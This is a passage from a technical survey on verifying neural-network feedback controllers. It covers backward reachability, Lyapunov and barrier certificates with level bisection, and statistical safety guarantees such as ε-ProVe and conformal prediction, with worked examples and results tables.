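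The first grid had spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 combinations to check. The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, although the actual direction had hardly changed.

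Random simulation also found collisions, but it missed the faster ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. The controlled aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then searched for conditions under which the system is safe. With the controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000, the search found a real collision at 964. The proof does not apply to the original networks, so an operator must install the rounding layer to rely on it. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second, so it could miss one between checks, a problem that Clavière and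 colleagues had already solved.

These collisions are consistent with the earlier positive results. A forward study proved a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, safe for speeds of exactly 200 and 185 feet per second, using 227 processor-hours. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved their rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. The partial proof by Clavière and colleagues also holds for only one pair of speeds, and it starts with the aircraft much closer together. The result depends on the speeds, the starting distance and the version of the networks, so a safety claim means little unless it specifies all three. All the collisions come from an early prototype, so they do not show how the system in service behaves.

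### Meeting in the middle

Reversing a step is harder when a disturbance such as wind can push the system to several different next states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes states that must reach a target under every possible disturbance from states that may reach it under some disturbance. Suppose that the next state is x′ = 0.5x + ε, with a disturbance ε between −0.1 and 0.1, and that the target is |x′| ≤ 0.3. A state must reach the target if |x| ≤ 0.4 and may reach it if |x| ≤ 0.8. A proof that the system reaches a goal uses the set of states that must reach it, and any approximation of that set has to lie inside the true one. To prove that the system avoids danger, the computed set has to include every state that may reach an unsafe state.

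The method encloses a may-set by finding the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which one step can lead into the target. The first result is a loose box, because the linear bounds on the plant and the network must hold over the whole operating domain. The method then treats this box as the new domain, computes tighter bounds on it and repeats. On a problem of controlling an aircraft's orientation, this made the box about 200 times smaller.

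To approximate a must-set from the inside, the most successful variant samples points from an outer box and keeps those from which the system is sure to enter the goal. It fits the largest possible box inside the convex hull of these points, then checks that box with a forward tube. If any part of the tube lies outside the goal, the method searches again within the rejected box. An older method, BURNS, returned larger sets on the easiest of three problems but found no usable set on the other two.

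FABRIC divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. It proves that the system reaches the goal by checking that the forward tube at step F lies inside the goal's must-set. It proves that the system avoids the unsafe states by checking that the tube never touches them up to step F and, at step F, does not overlap any of their may-sets from the last B steps. Akinwande and colleagues use at least three forward steps for every backward one, because a backward step takes more computation. The table gives times in seconds for the smallest of three networks per problem. One forward run checks both properties, so its time is best compared with the sum of the two FABRIC times.

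| Problem | Steps forward and backward | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 15 + 5 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Car (Unicycle) | 47 + 3 | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Aircraft orientation | 8 + 2 | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |

Only the car problem became faster overall. Replacing 3 of its 50 forward steps more than halved the total time, probably because the last steps of a tube are the hardest to bound. For the aircraft, avoiding danger took less time than the forward analysis, but building and checking the must-set took longer than the time saved.

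Akinwande and colleagues test one starting set per problem. The backward sets depend only on the goal and the unsafe states, so a partition algorithm could compute them once and reuse them for every cell, shortening each cell's tube by B steps. The experiments do not include this reuse. How much it would help in reaching a goal depends on the size of the computed must-set, which is a single box and may miss much of an irregular region.

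## Bisecting on the size of an invariant set

A region given as a list of cells or polytopes can run to thousands of entries. A function V that assigns a number to every state can describe a region more compactly. The certified region is then a sublevel set of V, which contains every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ for some level ρ. This set can have curved sides and slant in any direction, but for a given V, ρ alone determines it. A larger ρ gives a larger set, so finding a large region means finding the largest ρ for which the set can be certified.

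### Lyapunov, barrier and storage functions

The proof has to show that the sublevel set is invariant. Papers use three kinds of function for this.

A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle. It is positive everywhere else and decreases at every step. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues write the decrease as

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where x′ is the state one step after x, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. If this holds for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ, the next state is also in the sublevel set. V keeps shrinking by at least the same fraction, so the system converges to the equilibrium as well. The starts from which a system converges make up its region of attraction, and a certified sublevel set is a proven part of that region.

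A barrier function B proves that the system stays in a set, but not that it converges. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) requires B(x′) ≤ aB(x) for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0, where x′ is the next state and a ≥ 0. The right-hand side is then never positive, so the next state also has B ≤ 0. If every state with B ≤ 0 is permitted, the system is safe.

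A storage function extends the Lyapunov idea to systems with disturbances. It satisfies

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ γ²|d|² − |e|²

where d is the disturbance and e is an output that should stay small. Adding this up over a run shows that the total of |e|² is at most γ² times the total of |d|², plus the starting value of V. The number γ therefore limits how much the system amplifies disturbances. Other expressions can replace the right-hand side, which control theorists call the supply rate. With no disturbance, V decreases whenever e is not zero.

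### The search on the clipped controller

In the one-variable example, the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x between −1 and 1, x′ = 1.5x − 1 above 1, and the mirror image below −1. With V = |x|, the sublevel set at level ρ is the interval from −ρ to ρ. A level passes if V strictly decreases from every state in that interval except 0. The level ρ = 1 passes because the state halves at every step, and ρ = 4 fails because a state at 4 moves to 5. Bisection tests the midpoint of the bracket from 1 to 4 and keeps the half whose lower end passes and whose upper end fails.

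| Candidate ρ | State after x = ρ | Result | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.75 | fails | [1, 2.5] |
| 1.75 | 1.625 | passes | [1.75, 2.5] |
| 2.125 | 2.1875 | fails | [1.75, 2.125] |
| 1.9375 | 1.90625 | passes | [1.9375, 2.125] |

The true limit is the fixed point at 2, where the state is safe but V doesn't decrease. After four candidates, the search has certified the interval from −1.9375 to 1.9375 as safe for all time and proved that the system converges to 0 from anywhere in it. The cell-to-cell graph reached a similar limit, 1.96875, with 32 cells, but did not prove convergence. Ten candidates would narrow the bracket to a width of 0.003.

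A failed candidate does not prove that any starting state is unsafe, because V can rise for a few steps on a run that never comes near danger. The safety of states outside the accepted set is therefore unknown.

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN needs a box as its input rather than a sublevel set. Trying to prove that V decreases on the whole box from −3 to 3 would fail because of states such as 2.5, even though ρ = 1.75 is valid. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition so that every x in the box must satisfy at least one of two statements: V(x) > ρ, or V decreases from x. If the sublevel set reaches the sides of the box, the proof must also show that the next state stays in the box.

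The decrease approaches zero near the equilibrium. In the example it is 0.5|x|, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail near 0. Tools usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium for this reason.

### Bisection for a pendulum with disturbances

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) apply this search to an inverted pendulum in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. The motor's torque limit is only about 2% above the torque gravity exerts on the rod when it is horizontal, and a disturbance of up to a tenth of that limit acts on the motor. The neural controller has a memory of two numbers, so V depends on four variables: angle, angular velocity and the two memory values.

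A level ρ must pass two tests for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance. The invariance test requires V(x′) ≤ ρ, and the performance test requires the storage inequality above to hold with γ = 100. This performance bound is loose, because it allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5, in combined radians and radians per second, when the disturbance stays at its limit of 0.075. Invariance is therefore the more useful guarantee under a constant disturbance.

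After training, the search for ρ works as follows:

1. Estimate ρ_max, the largest level whose sublevel set fits inside the box used in training, by minimizing V on the faces of the box.
2. Test about 0.95ρ_max. If it passes, search between this level and a multiple of ρ_max. If it fails, search between a fraction of ρ_max and this level.
3. For each new candidate, look for a counterexample by gradient search. If there is one, reject the candidate without calling the verifier.
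4. Otherwise, run α,β-CROWN on the invariance test. If it fails, lower the upper end of the bracket to the candidate and return to step 3.
5. Run α,β-CROWN on the performance test. If it passes, raise the lower end of the bracket to the candidate. If not, lower the upper end.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the bracket is narrower than a set tolerance.

Like the simulations that guide a partition, the gradient search in step 3 only saves verifier time, because it can reject a level but never accept one.

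Another shortcut is to verify each candidate only inside a box. Junnarkar and colleagues sample points of the sublevel set, draw a box around them and add a small margin. A smaller box gives tighter bounds, but the verifier never checks any part of the sublevel set that lies outside it. In this experiment, V is a quadratic function multiplied by a neural factor that never falls below 0.5, so every state with V ≤ ρ lies in the ellipsoid where the quadratic function is at most 2ρ. Verifying inside a box around that ellipsoid would therefore cover the whole sublevel set.

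The table shows the certified areas for this experiment and a second one. The second has no separate disturbance, but the motor's torque can differ from the command by up to 25%. The areas are projections onto angle and velocity, which can make a region look larger than it is for any one value of the controller's memory.

| Method | Area with disturbance (rad²/s) | Time | Area with uncertain torque (rad²/s) | Time |
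|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, initial controller and V | 0.16 | 2 seconds | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 minutes | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 36 minutes | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 minutes | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

Most of the increase in area comes from the proof method. The first two rows use the same controller and V, but with a disturbance, the area in the second row is 51 times as large. The older method encloses the sine function and the torque limit in quadratic inequalities, which allow much behaviour that is impossible for the pendulum, while α,β-CROWN bounds the actual functions. Training V and the controller increases the area by another 52%.

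For the trained controller with a disturbance, the verifier certified an area of 12.5, and gradient search found no counterexample up to 13.1. A perfect verifier could certify at most 5% more area for this controller and this V, assuming that every level above a failed one also fails. Before training, the two areas were practically equal, at 8.2. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to the trained V, which is more complicated and so harder to bound.

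### When bisection misses the largest set

Bisection assumes that once a level fails, every higher level fails too. This is true of a decrease condition, because a state from which V fails to decrease also belongs to every larger sublevel set.

Under disturbance, a set can be too small to be invariant as well as too large. Suppose a disturbance between −0.4 and 0.4 acts on the clipped-controller system at every step. For ρ up to 1, the furthest possible next state is 0.5ρ + 0.4, which is within ρ only if ρ is at least 0.8. For larger ρ, it is 1.5ρ − 0.6, which is within ρ only if ρ is at most 1.2. The set is therefore invariant exactly when ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, inclusive. Smaller sets fail because the disturbance can push the state outward by more than the controller pulls it back.

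A bisection that starts from the bracket [0, 3] tests 1.5 and then 0.75. Both fail, so it tests only smaller levels and finds none that passes, although ρ = 1 would have passed. The tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a theorem with the same lower limit. If V(x′) is at most (1 − κ)V(x) plus a disturbance term of at most ν, the theorem requires ρ to be at least ν/κ, which is 0.8 when κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4.

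The procedure of Junnarkar and colleagues includes an invariance test, so it can miss valid levels in the same way. Starting near the largest level that fits in the training box makes this less likely. If the verifier times out on a valid level, the search also lowers the upper end of its bracket. None of these errors affects soundness, because each accepted level has its own proof. A user who gets a small region, or none, can test a few levels spread across the range before concluding that nothing larger is provable.

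### Adjusting the level during one verifier run

In a bisection, the verifier repeats much of its work for each new candidate. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the level while the verifier runs. The paper treats time as continuous, so its decrease condition requires the rate of change of V along the motion to be negative at all states with V between a low level c₁ and a high level c₂. If the motion also points inward wherever the region V ≤ c₂ meets the side of the box, every trajectory that starts in that region enters the smaller region V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

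The verifier divides the box into cells and bounds V and its rate of change on each. If some cells remain unproved, it searches the one with the worst bound for a counterexample. If it finds one, it takes the value v of V at that point and moves the nearer end of the ring just past v, by raising c₁ or lowering c₂. It then splits the unproved cells and continues. Proved cells stay proved because the new ring is part of the old one.

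The same idea works on the clipped controller without a disturbance. Suppose c₂ starts at 4 and the cell from 0.5 to 1.5 already has a proof. A counterexample at 2.4 lowers c₂ to just below 2.4, and another at 2.1 lowers it to just below 2.1. The cell from 0.5 to 1.5 needs no further work, whereas bisection would have started a new run for each of these levels.

On six systems with two state variables, the method took 3 to 4 seconds per system, while dReal, an older solver for nonlinear inequalities, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The comparison changes both the verifier and the search, so it does not show how much time the moving levels save. On cart-pole, which has four state variables, the method took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. Even when a single number describes the region, the proof can require checking an enormous number of cells.

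For a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues could verify only the ring between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001, and this took 58 hours. Verifying even this thin ring proves that the set V ≤ 0.2 is invariant, because a continuous trajectory would have to cross the ring to leave. It does not prove that the system converges.

In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) also use counterexamples to set the level, but do so before the verifier runs. They search a grid or random samples for the lowest level at which some state and disturbance violate a condition, and choose a candidate level just below it. The verifier checks this candidate, and bisection refines it, usually with little gain. The resulting set is part of a safe robust domain of attraction, the set of starting states from which the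 system converges to a target set without leaving the permitted states, whatever the disturbances.

### Training V and the controller for a larger region

The shape of V limits how much of the true region any sublevel set can cover. Suppose the motor in the one-variable example is weaker in one direction, so that u cannot exceed 0.5, and no disturbance acts on it. States below −1 then diverge, while those between −1 and 2 still converge. With V = |x|, the search approaches the interval from −1 to 1. With the same controller, but with V equal to x for positive states and −2x for negative ones, it approaches the interval from −1 to 2, which is 50% longer.

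Junnarkar and colleagues find such a shape through training. They pick 1,024 states at which the initial V lies between 0.75 and about 1.3 times its starting level, and add a penalty for each of these states that falls outside the current sublevel set. They add other penalties wherever random sampling or gradient search finds a violation. When the gradient search has found none for several rounds, they simulate from a larger box and extend the training box to contain the runs that converge.

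Li and colleagues train V to imitate a function that rises to exactly 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, so a level close to 1 covers nearly all of it. The first stage of the method chooses training points on both sides of the current edge. Random points would rarely work, because the final cart-pole region fills less than 1% of its box. The second stage removes counterexamples. Without it, simulated cart-pole runs from the region all converged, but the verifier could not certify the region in any trial. With both stages, it certified the region in every trial.

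On the seven systems with a full formal proof, the regions were between about 2 and 330 times as large as the best earlier ones. For pendulums, the area depends partly on how the model counts angles. With the weak motor, the training box grew from 1 radian either way to 27.6, more than four full turns, so the region may contain the same physical position several times. The paper's largest factor, about 150,000, is for the six-variable quadrotor, but the full region there is not certified because it passed only a gradient search for counterexamples. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found counterexamples, and the evidence is about a million simulated runs that converged.

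Training also has to include the disturbances that the certificate should cover. Serry and colleagues trained neural networks for V, not for the controller, with and without disturbances on three systems. When verification left out disturbances, the networks trained without them gave larger regions. When verification included disturbances, those networks failed certification on two systems (a power system with uncertain damping and a rod with an uncertain pivot position). The networks trained with disturbances passed on all three and gave the largest regions. Simple ellipsoids also passed on all three but gave smaller regions. Training with disturbances required more computation to prepare the data, since each training state needed 1,000 or 3,000 simulated disturbance sequences. For the rod, this preparation took 11 minutes instead of 1 second.

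### Keeping the valid part of a learned barrier

A learned barrier function may satisfy its condition on only part of the state space. Vaisi and colleagues keep the level at zero and use a network verifier to find safe states from which B(x′) ≤ aB(x) holds. Within these states, they look for a complete connected component of the set B ≤ 0, on which the barrier is valid. A defect in one component then does not rule out another, whereas bisecting on the level would have to shrink every component until the defect disappeared.

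In discrete time, a piece can satisfy the barrier condition and still not be invariant. Suppose B ≤ 0 on the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 5 to 6, but only the first interval is safe. If a state at 1 moves to 5.5, B stays at or below zero, but the system is now unsafe. Vaisi and colleagues therefore bound how far the state can move in one step and check that B is positive everywhere within that distance outside the piece. Their method requires a barrier network with a single hidden layer, whose linear regions have flat borders that an algorithm can list efficiently.

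In continuous time, a trajectory cannot jump out of a set without crossing its border. By Nagumo's theorem, it stays inside if the motion never points outward on the border. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) use this in *SEEV* for control barrier functions, which require only that some available action keeps the system inside. Their verifier checks only the linear pieces of the network that the border crosses. They also train the network so that the border crosses fewer pieces, and add every counterexample from the verifier to the training data.

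### Enlarging a fixed shape by partitioning

Engineers sometimes have to use a given shape, such as a polytope formed by limits on angles and speeds. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, keep the shape fixed and bisect on a scale factor α. The original polytope is the set of states x with Fᵢx ≤ gᵢ for every side i, and the scaled polytope replaces gᵢ with αgᵢ. The scaled polytope is also a sublevel set, V(x) ≤ α, where V(x) is the largest of the ratios Fᵢx/gᵢ and α replaces ρ.

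The proof has to show that Fᵢx′ stays below the limit for every side. A convex function on a polytope takes its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners would be enough if Fᵢx′ were convex. It may not be, so the method adds a quadratic term that makes it convex. This term also makes the test stricter than necessary, by an amount that grows with the square of the polytope's width. Dividing the polytope into cells and checking the corners of each one reduces this excess.

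Modares and colleagues tested this on a motor-driven link with four state variables and no disturbance. The controller comes from 80 steps of recorded data and is not a neural network. The largest certified α was 0.445 with a single cell, 0.791 with 2 × 2 cells, and 0.891 with both 4 × 4 and 8 × 8. Because volume grows with the fourth power of α, increasing α from 0.445 to 0.891 makes the certified region about 16 times as large. Some of this growth may come from the controller, which the method chooses together with the proof.

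The nonlinear terms depend on only two of the four variables, so the cuts run along only those two dimensions, and the finest useful partition has 16 cells instead of 256. Once the excess from the quadratic term is small enough, further cuts change nothing, and a larger region presumably requires a different shape or a different kind of controller.

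## Regions with a statistical guarantee

The certified regions described so far contain no unsafe points if their models are right, but the proofs can take hours or days even for a system with only a few state variables. Statistical methods replace the verifier with random samples. They can handle networks too large for exact methods, but a small part of the region they return may be unsafe.

### Why a fast exact list is unlikely

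Marzari and colleagues call the task of listing every safe input the AllDNN-Verification problem. Given a network f, a domain X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to find

Γ = {x in X such that f(x) is in Y}

They show that this problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"). The better-known class NP contains questions about whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is easy to check. #P contains the corresponding questions about how many solutions exist. For example, whether any choice of true and false values satisfies the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is an NP question, and how many of the eight choices satisfy it is a #P question (the answer is four). A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would make every problem in #P fast to solve. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

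Earlier work by the same group proved that computing how much of a domain is unsafe is #P-hard, by translating logical formulas into networks. AllDNN-Verification is at least as hard, because an exact list of the safe regions lets us compute the unsafe volume by subtracting their total volume from that of the domain.

Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a count that is correct even to within a constant factor. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when there are no solutions, so the algorithm would also determine whether a solution exists, which is already NP-hard. Random sampling avoids this obstacle because its guarantee allows it to miss very small sets.

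### Testing a cell with samples

ε-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, is a partition algorithm that uses samples in place of a verifier. It assumes the network has one output, which is zero or more when the property holds. It runs the network on n random inputs from each cell and uses the lowest and highest outputs as bounds to decide whether to label the cell safe, label it unsafe or cut it.

Samples underestimate the range of outputs, whereas a verifier overestimates it, so ε-ProVe can label a cell safe when it contains unsafe inputs. A result published by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1942 limits this error. Suppose that less than a fraction R of the cell is safe. Each sample is then safe with a probability below R, and all n are safe with a probability below Rⁿ. If all n samples are safe, the confidence that at least a fraction R of the cell is safe is therefore

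α = 1 − Rⁿ

With R = 0.995 and n = 1,379, Rⁿ is just under 0.001, so 1,379 safe samples give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the cell is safe. The formula is the same for every network, whatever its size or number of inputs.

The other 0.5% may be a single pocket in which every input is unsafe. In the earlier example, the margin drops below zero only in a strip 0.0001 wide. With 1,379 samples, ε-ProVe would miss the strip 87% of the time and label the whole range from 0 to 1 safe. The statistical claim would still be true, because 99.99% of the range is safe.

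A pocket that is small in volume can still be wide. In a cell with two inputs, a square pocket with 0.5% of the cell's area is 7% as wide as the cell. With 22 inputs, as in some of the robot navigation networks that Marzari and colleagues tested, a cube-shaped pocket with 0.5% of the cell's volume is 79% as wide as the cell in every direction.

### Confidence over many cells

The 99.9% confidence applies to each cell separately. If the method tests 100 cells with 1,379 samples each, the chance of an error in at least one of them is at most 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. This sum, called a union bound, guarantees only 90% confidence that every accepted cell is at least 99.5% safe. With 1,000 cells, the sum reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

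Marzari and colleagues therefore choose the overall confidence α first and calculate the number of samples per cell from it:

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

where m is the number of regions. For 10,000 regions and an overall confidence of 99.9%, n is about 3,216, and they use 3,500. The number grows slowly because each extra sample multiplies the chance of error by 0.995.

The paper's theorem only requires m to be as large as the number of regions the method returns. But the method can wrongly accept any cell it tests, including cells it later cuts, so m should count the tests. The experiments allow up to 18 successive cuts, which can produce at most 524,287 cells. With 3,500 samples per cell, a union bound over all of them gives 98.7% confidence instead of 99.9%. Using 4,006 samples per cell would restore the 99.9%.

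The theorem also guarantees that the returned boxes cover most of the safe set, provided that set consists of boxes that each fill more than a fraction 1 − R of the domain, which is 0.5% here. One of the test networks produced 335 separate safe boxes, which cannot all be that large, so the theorem does not guarantee the coverage measured in the experiments.

### Comparison with exact counts

For three networks with two inputs each, Marzari and colleagues could compute the exact safe share by repeated verification, which took more than three hours per network. ε-ProVe took less than half a second.

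| Network | Exact safe share | Exact method | ε-ProVe safe share | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 79.10% | 234 minutes | 78.50% | 0.4 seconds |
| Model_2_56 | 44.46% | 196 minutes | 43.69% | 0.3 seconds |
| Model_2_68 | 31.72% | 210 minutes | 31.07% | 0.3 seconds |

Exact counting was infeasible for the larger networks, so the safe volume found by ε-ProVe was compared with the share of a million random samples that were safe. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, ε-ProVe took less than 30 seconds and missed at most 2.7% of the safe volume. On two navigation networks with some unsafe inputs, it took about a minute and missed 4% to 5%.

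The exact method found no unsafe inputs in 250 of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for the third network in the table. The other two had unsafe shares of 0.031% and 0.049%, about a tenth of what the guarantee allows. A sound method would not have returned either of these boxes, though both are small.

These tests concern a single output of the network. Wilks's formula would also apply to the safety margin of a whole simulated run. In a closed loop, however, sampling is not always faster than proof. In the cart-pole experiment by Geng and colleagues, one verifier call took about as long as 40 simulations, so testing a cell with 3,500 simulations would take as long as almost 90 calls. Sampling is most useful where the verifier's bounds are too loose to show whether any cell of a practical size is safe.

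### Learning the boxes from labelled samples

ε-ProVe can return thousands of small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, treat the search for fewer, larger boxes as a learning problem. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network's output has the desired property. It then trains many shallow decision trees to separate the two labels. Each leaf of a tree is a box, and a leaf that contains only inputs with the property is a candidate. RF-ProVe draws new samples in each candidate and discards it if even one lacks the property.

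The table compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with *PREMAP*, whose sound preimages contain no wrong inputs. Each entry gives the number of regions, the estimated share of the preimage they cover, and the time.

| Network | *PREMAP* | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.7 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
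| Lunar lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Formation flight | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target for formation flight. In exchange, between 0.06% and 0.3% of the volume it returned was wrong.

The new samples matter because a leaf with few training points can look pure by chance. They reduced the error from about 3.5% to 0.3% for the lunar lander and formation flight. RF-ProVe skips the new draw if a leaf already contains enough training points. Wilks's formula does not strictly cover this shortcut, because the algorithm used those same points to select the leaf. The boxes may also overlap, so the limit of 0.5% per box does not carry over to their union. For example, if ten boxes share the same safe area but each contains a different unsafe area, the unsafe fraction of their union can exceed 0.5%.

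### A share of the region or a chance per run

Wilks's bound limits how much of a region is unsafe, not the chance that a particular run fails. If the controller and the plant are deterministic, the same start always has the same outcome, so an operator whose usual start lies in the unsafe 0.5% will see a failure on every run from there.

When the system itself behaves randomly, even a single start has a probability of failure. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, bound this probability for aircraft that avoid each other by climbing or descending. In their model, the intruder accelerates upward, downward or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot reacts to each advisory one second late and, after an advisory to climb or descend, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. As in the cell-to-cell graph, a network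 verifier finds which advisories are possible in each cell. The method then bounds the probability P(c) that a run from cell c ends in a near collision:

P(c) = max over possible advisories of Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and the inner maximum is over every cell c′ that the aircraft could enter under that outcome. Cells that overlap a near collision have P = 1. If a cell allows only one advisory with three equally likely outcomes, and the worst cells they can lead to have bounds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, then the cell's bound is their average, 0.09.

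Taking the worst cell at every step can make the bound useless. In a simplified problem where the intruder descends at one fixed rate, the first bound for a conflict 40 seconds away was 1. Splitting cells whose possible next cells had very different bounds lowered it to 0.0305. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability is below 0.0605 from every starting state in the model with 40 seconds to go, which took about ten days of computing. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

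This bound holds for every state in every cell, so it has no sampling error and leaves no unsafe pocket. A user could set a limit, such as 5%, and define the region as all cells with a bound below it. But the bound depends on the assumed probabilities, so the 0.0605 figure no longer applies if pilots accelerate the wrong way more than 20% of the time.

### A guarantee for the next run

Conformal prediction uses a set of earlier cases, called the calibration data, to give a guarantee about a future case drawn in the same way. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, applied it to a network that steers a simulated car past three obstacles to a target. They simulated 1,000 runs with random starts and disturbances and scored each by how far it strayed from a series of safe boxes or missed the target, and every run scored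 zero.

Among 1,001 runs drawn in the same way, each is equally likely to have the worst score. The next run therefore has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring worse than all 1,000 earlier ones, so it is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%.

This figure is an average over all the sets of 1,000 calibration runs that Xu and colleagues could have drawn, so the figure for the set they did draw may be lower. By Wilks's formula, 1,000 safe runs give only 63% confidence that at least 99.9% of all runs are safe. At 99.9% confidence, the bound drops to 99.3%, and raising it to 99.9% would take 6,905 safe runs.

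The guarantee also covers only runs that resemble the calibration data. The simulated disturbances were independent at each step, so the guarantee does not cover a steady side wind that pushes the car the same way throughout a run. It also does not cover runs by an operator who always starts from the same corner. Xu and colleagues enlarged the starting set by 10%, 20% and 30% and simulated 1,000 new runs for each size, all of which were also safe.

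In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to systems with unknown equations. They train a network to predict the next state and use 1,000 runs to calibrate error margins for its predictions. Then they check whether the predicted states, widened by these margins, stay clear of the unsafe ones. On cart-pole, they could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while controllers from five other training methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20.

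The final bound starts with the share of 2,000 test starts that pass, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and multiplies the result by 90% for the margins and 95% for the sampling. Even a controller that passes from every test start therefore gets a guarantee of only 83%. The theorem also assumes that the 90% holds for each start separately, but standard conformal prediction provides it only on average over starts. The margins could fail almost every time from a few starts and still hold 90% of the time on average.

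### Training on sampled failures and proving the result

Sampling errors do not invalidate a certificate if sampling only guides the training and an exact verifier makes the final check. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a function V that works like a barrier function. Every state with V(x) ≤ 0 must be permitted, and the next state must also have V ≤ 0. An older method looks for violations by gradient search, which finds only isolated points.

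Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to mark out boxes where V violates a condition. They sample states from these boxes, keep those that violate the condition and retrain V on them. When they find no violations for a set number of rounds, the verifier checks the whole state space. If it can't prove both conditions, they add any counterexample it found to the data and continue training. A wrong box wastes samples, and the verifier still has to find any violation that the boxes missed.

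The table gives averages over three training runs. A start counts as safe if the system stays within its limits for 100 simulated steps. Coverage is the share of safe starts that the proved region contains.

| System | State variables | Gradient search | Boxes of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% in 219 s | 97.4% in 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% in 5,793 s | 94.6% in 1,287 s |
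| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% in 8,326 s | 45.0% in 1,970 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | no proof in 150 minutes | 61.6% in 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% in 7,955 s | 69.9% in 1,732 s |

Training was faster on every system, but the region grew substantially only for the robot arm. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on cart-pole to the boxes, which fit its curved borders poorly. On the robot arm, drawing states uniformly from the whole space produced no proof within 5,000 rounds, while using the boxes produced one after about 2,100. The proofs apply to a neural network that approximates the closed loop, so they hold for the original equations only as far as the approximation is accurate.

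### A "verified region" with known failures

*Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (Krishnan and Deka, 2026) uses the word "verified" in a much weaker sense. A Koopman model predicts a nonlinear system by translating its state into new coordinates in which the motion is nearly linear. Krishnan and Deka train one such model for a family of controllers and look for the region of controller settings, rather than of starting states, in which its predictions are reliable.

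A candidate region is tested by drawing 1,500 settings from it and simulating each one from a fixed list of starts. A setting passes if the prediction error stays below a limit and the system stays within its constraints. The region is accepted and called verified if at least 95% of the settings pass, so up to 75 of the tested settings in a verified region may have failed. By contrast, ε-ProVe never labels a cell safe if it has found even one unsafe sample there.

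Krishnan and Deka then repeat the test on 1,500 newly drawn settings. If 95% pass again, the true pass rate for settings drawn at random from the region is about 94% or more, at 95% confidence. They state that untested settings may fail and that a setting in the region is not guaranteed to stabilize the system, but a reader who sees only the term "verified region" would not know this.

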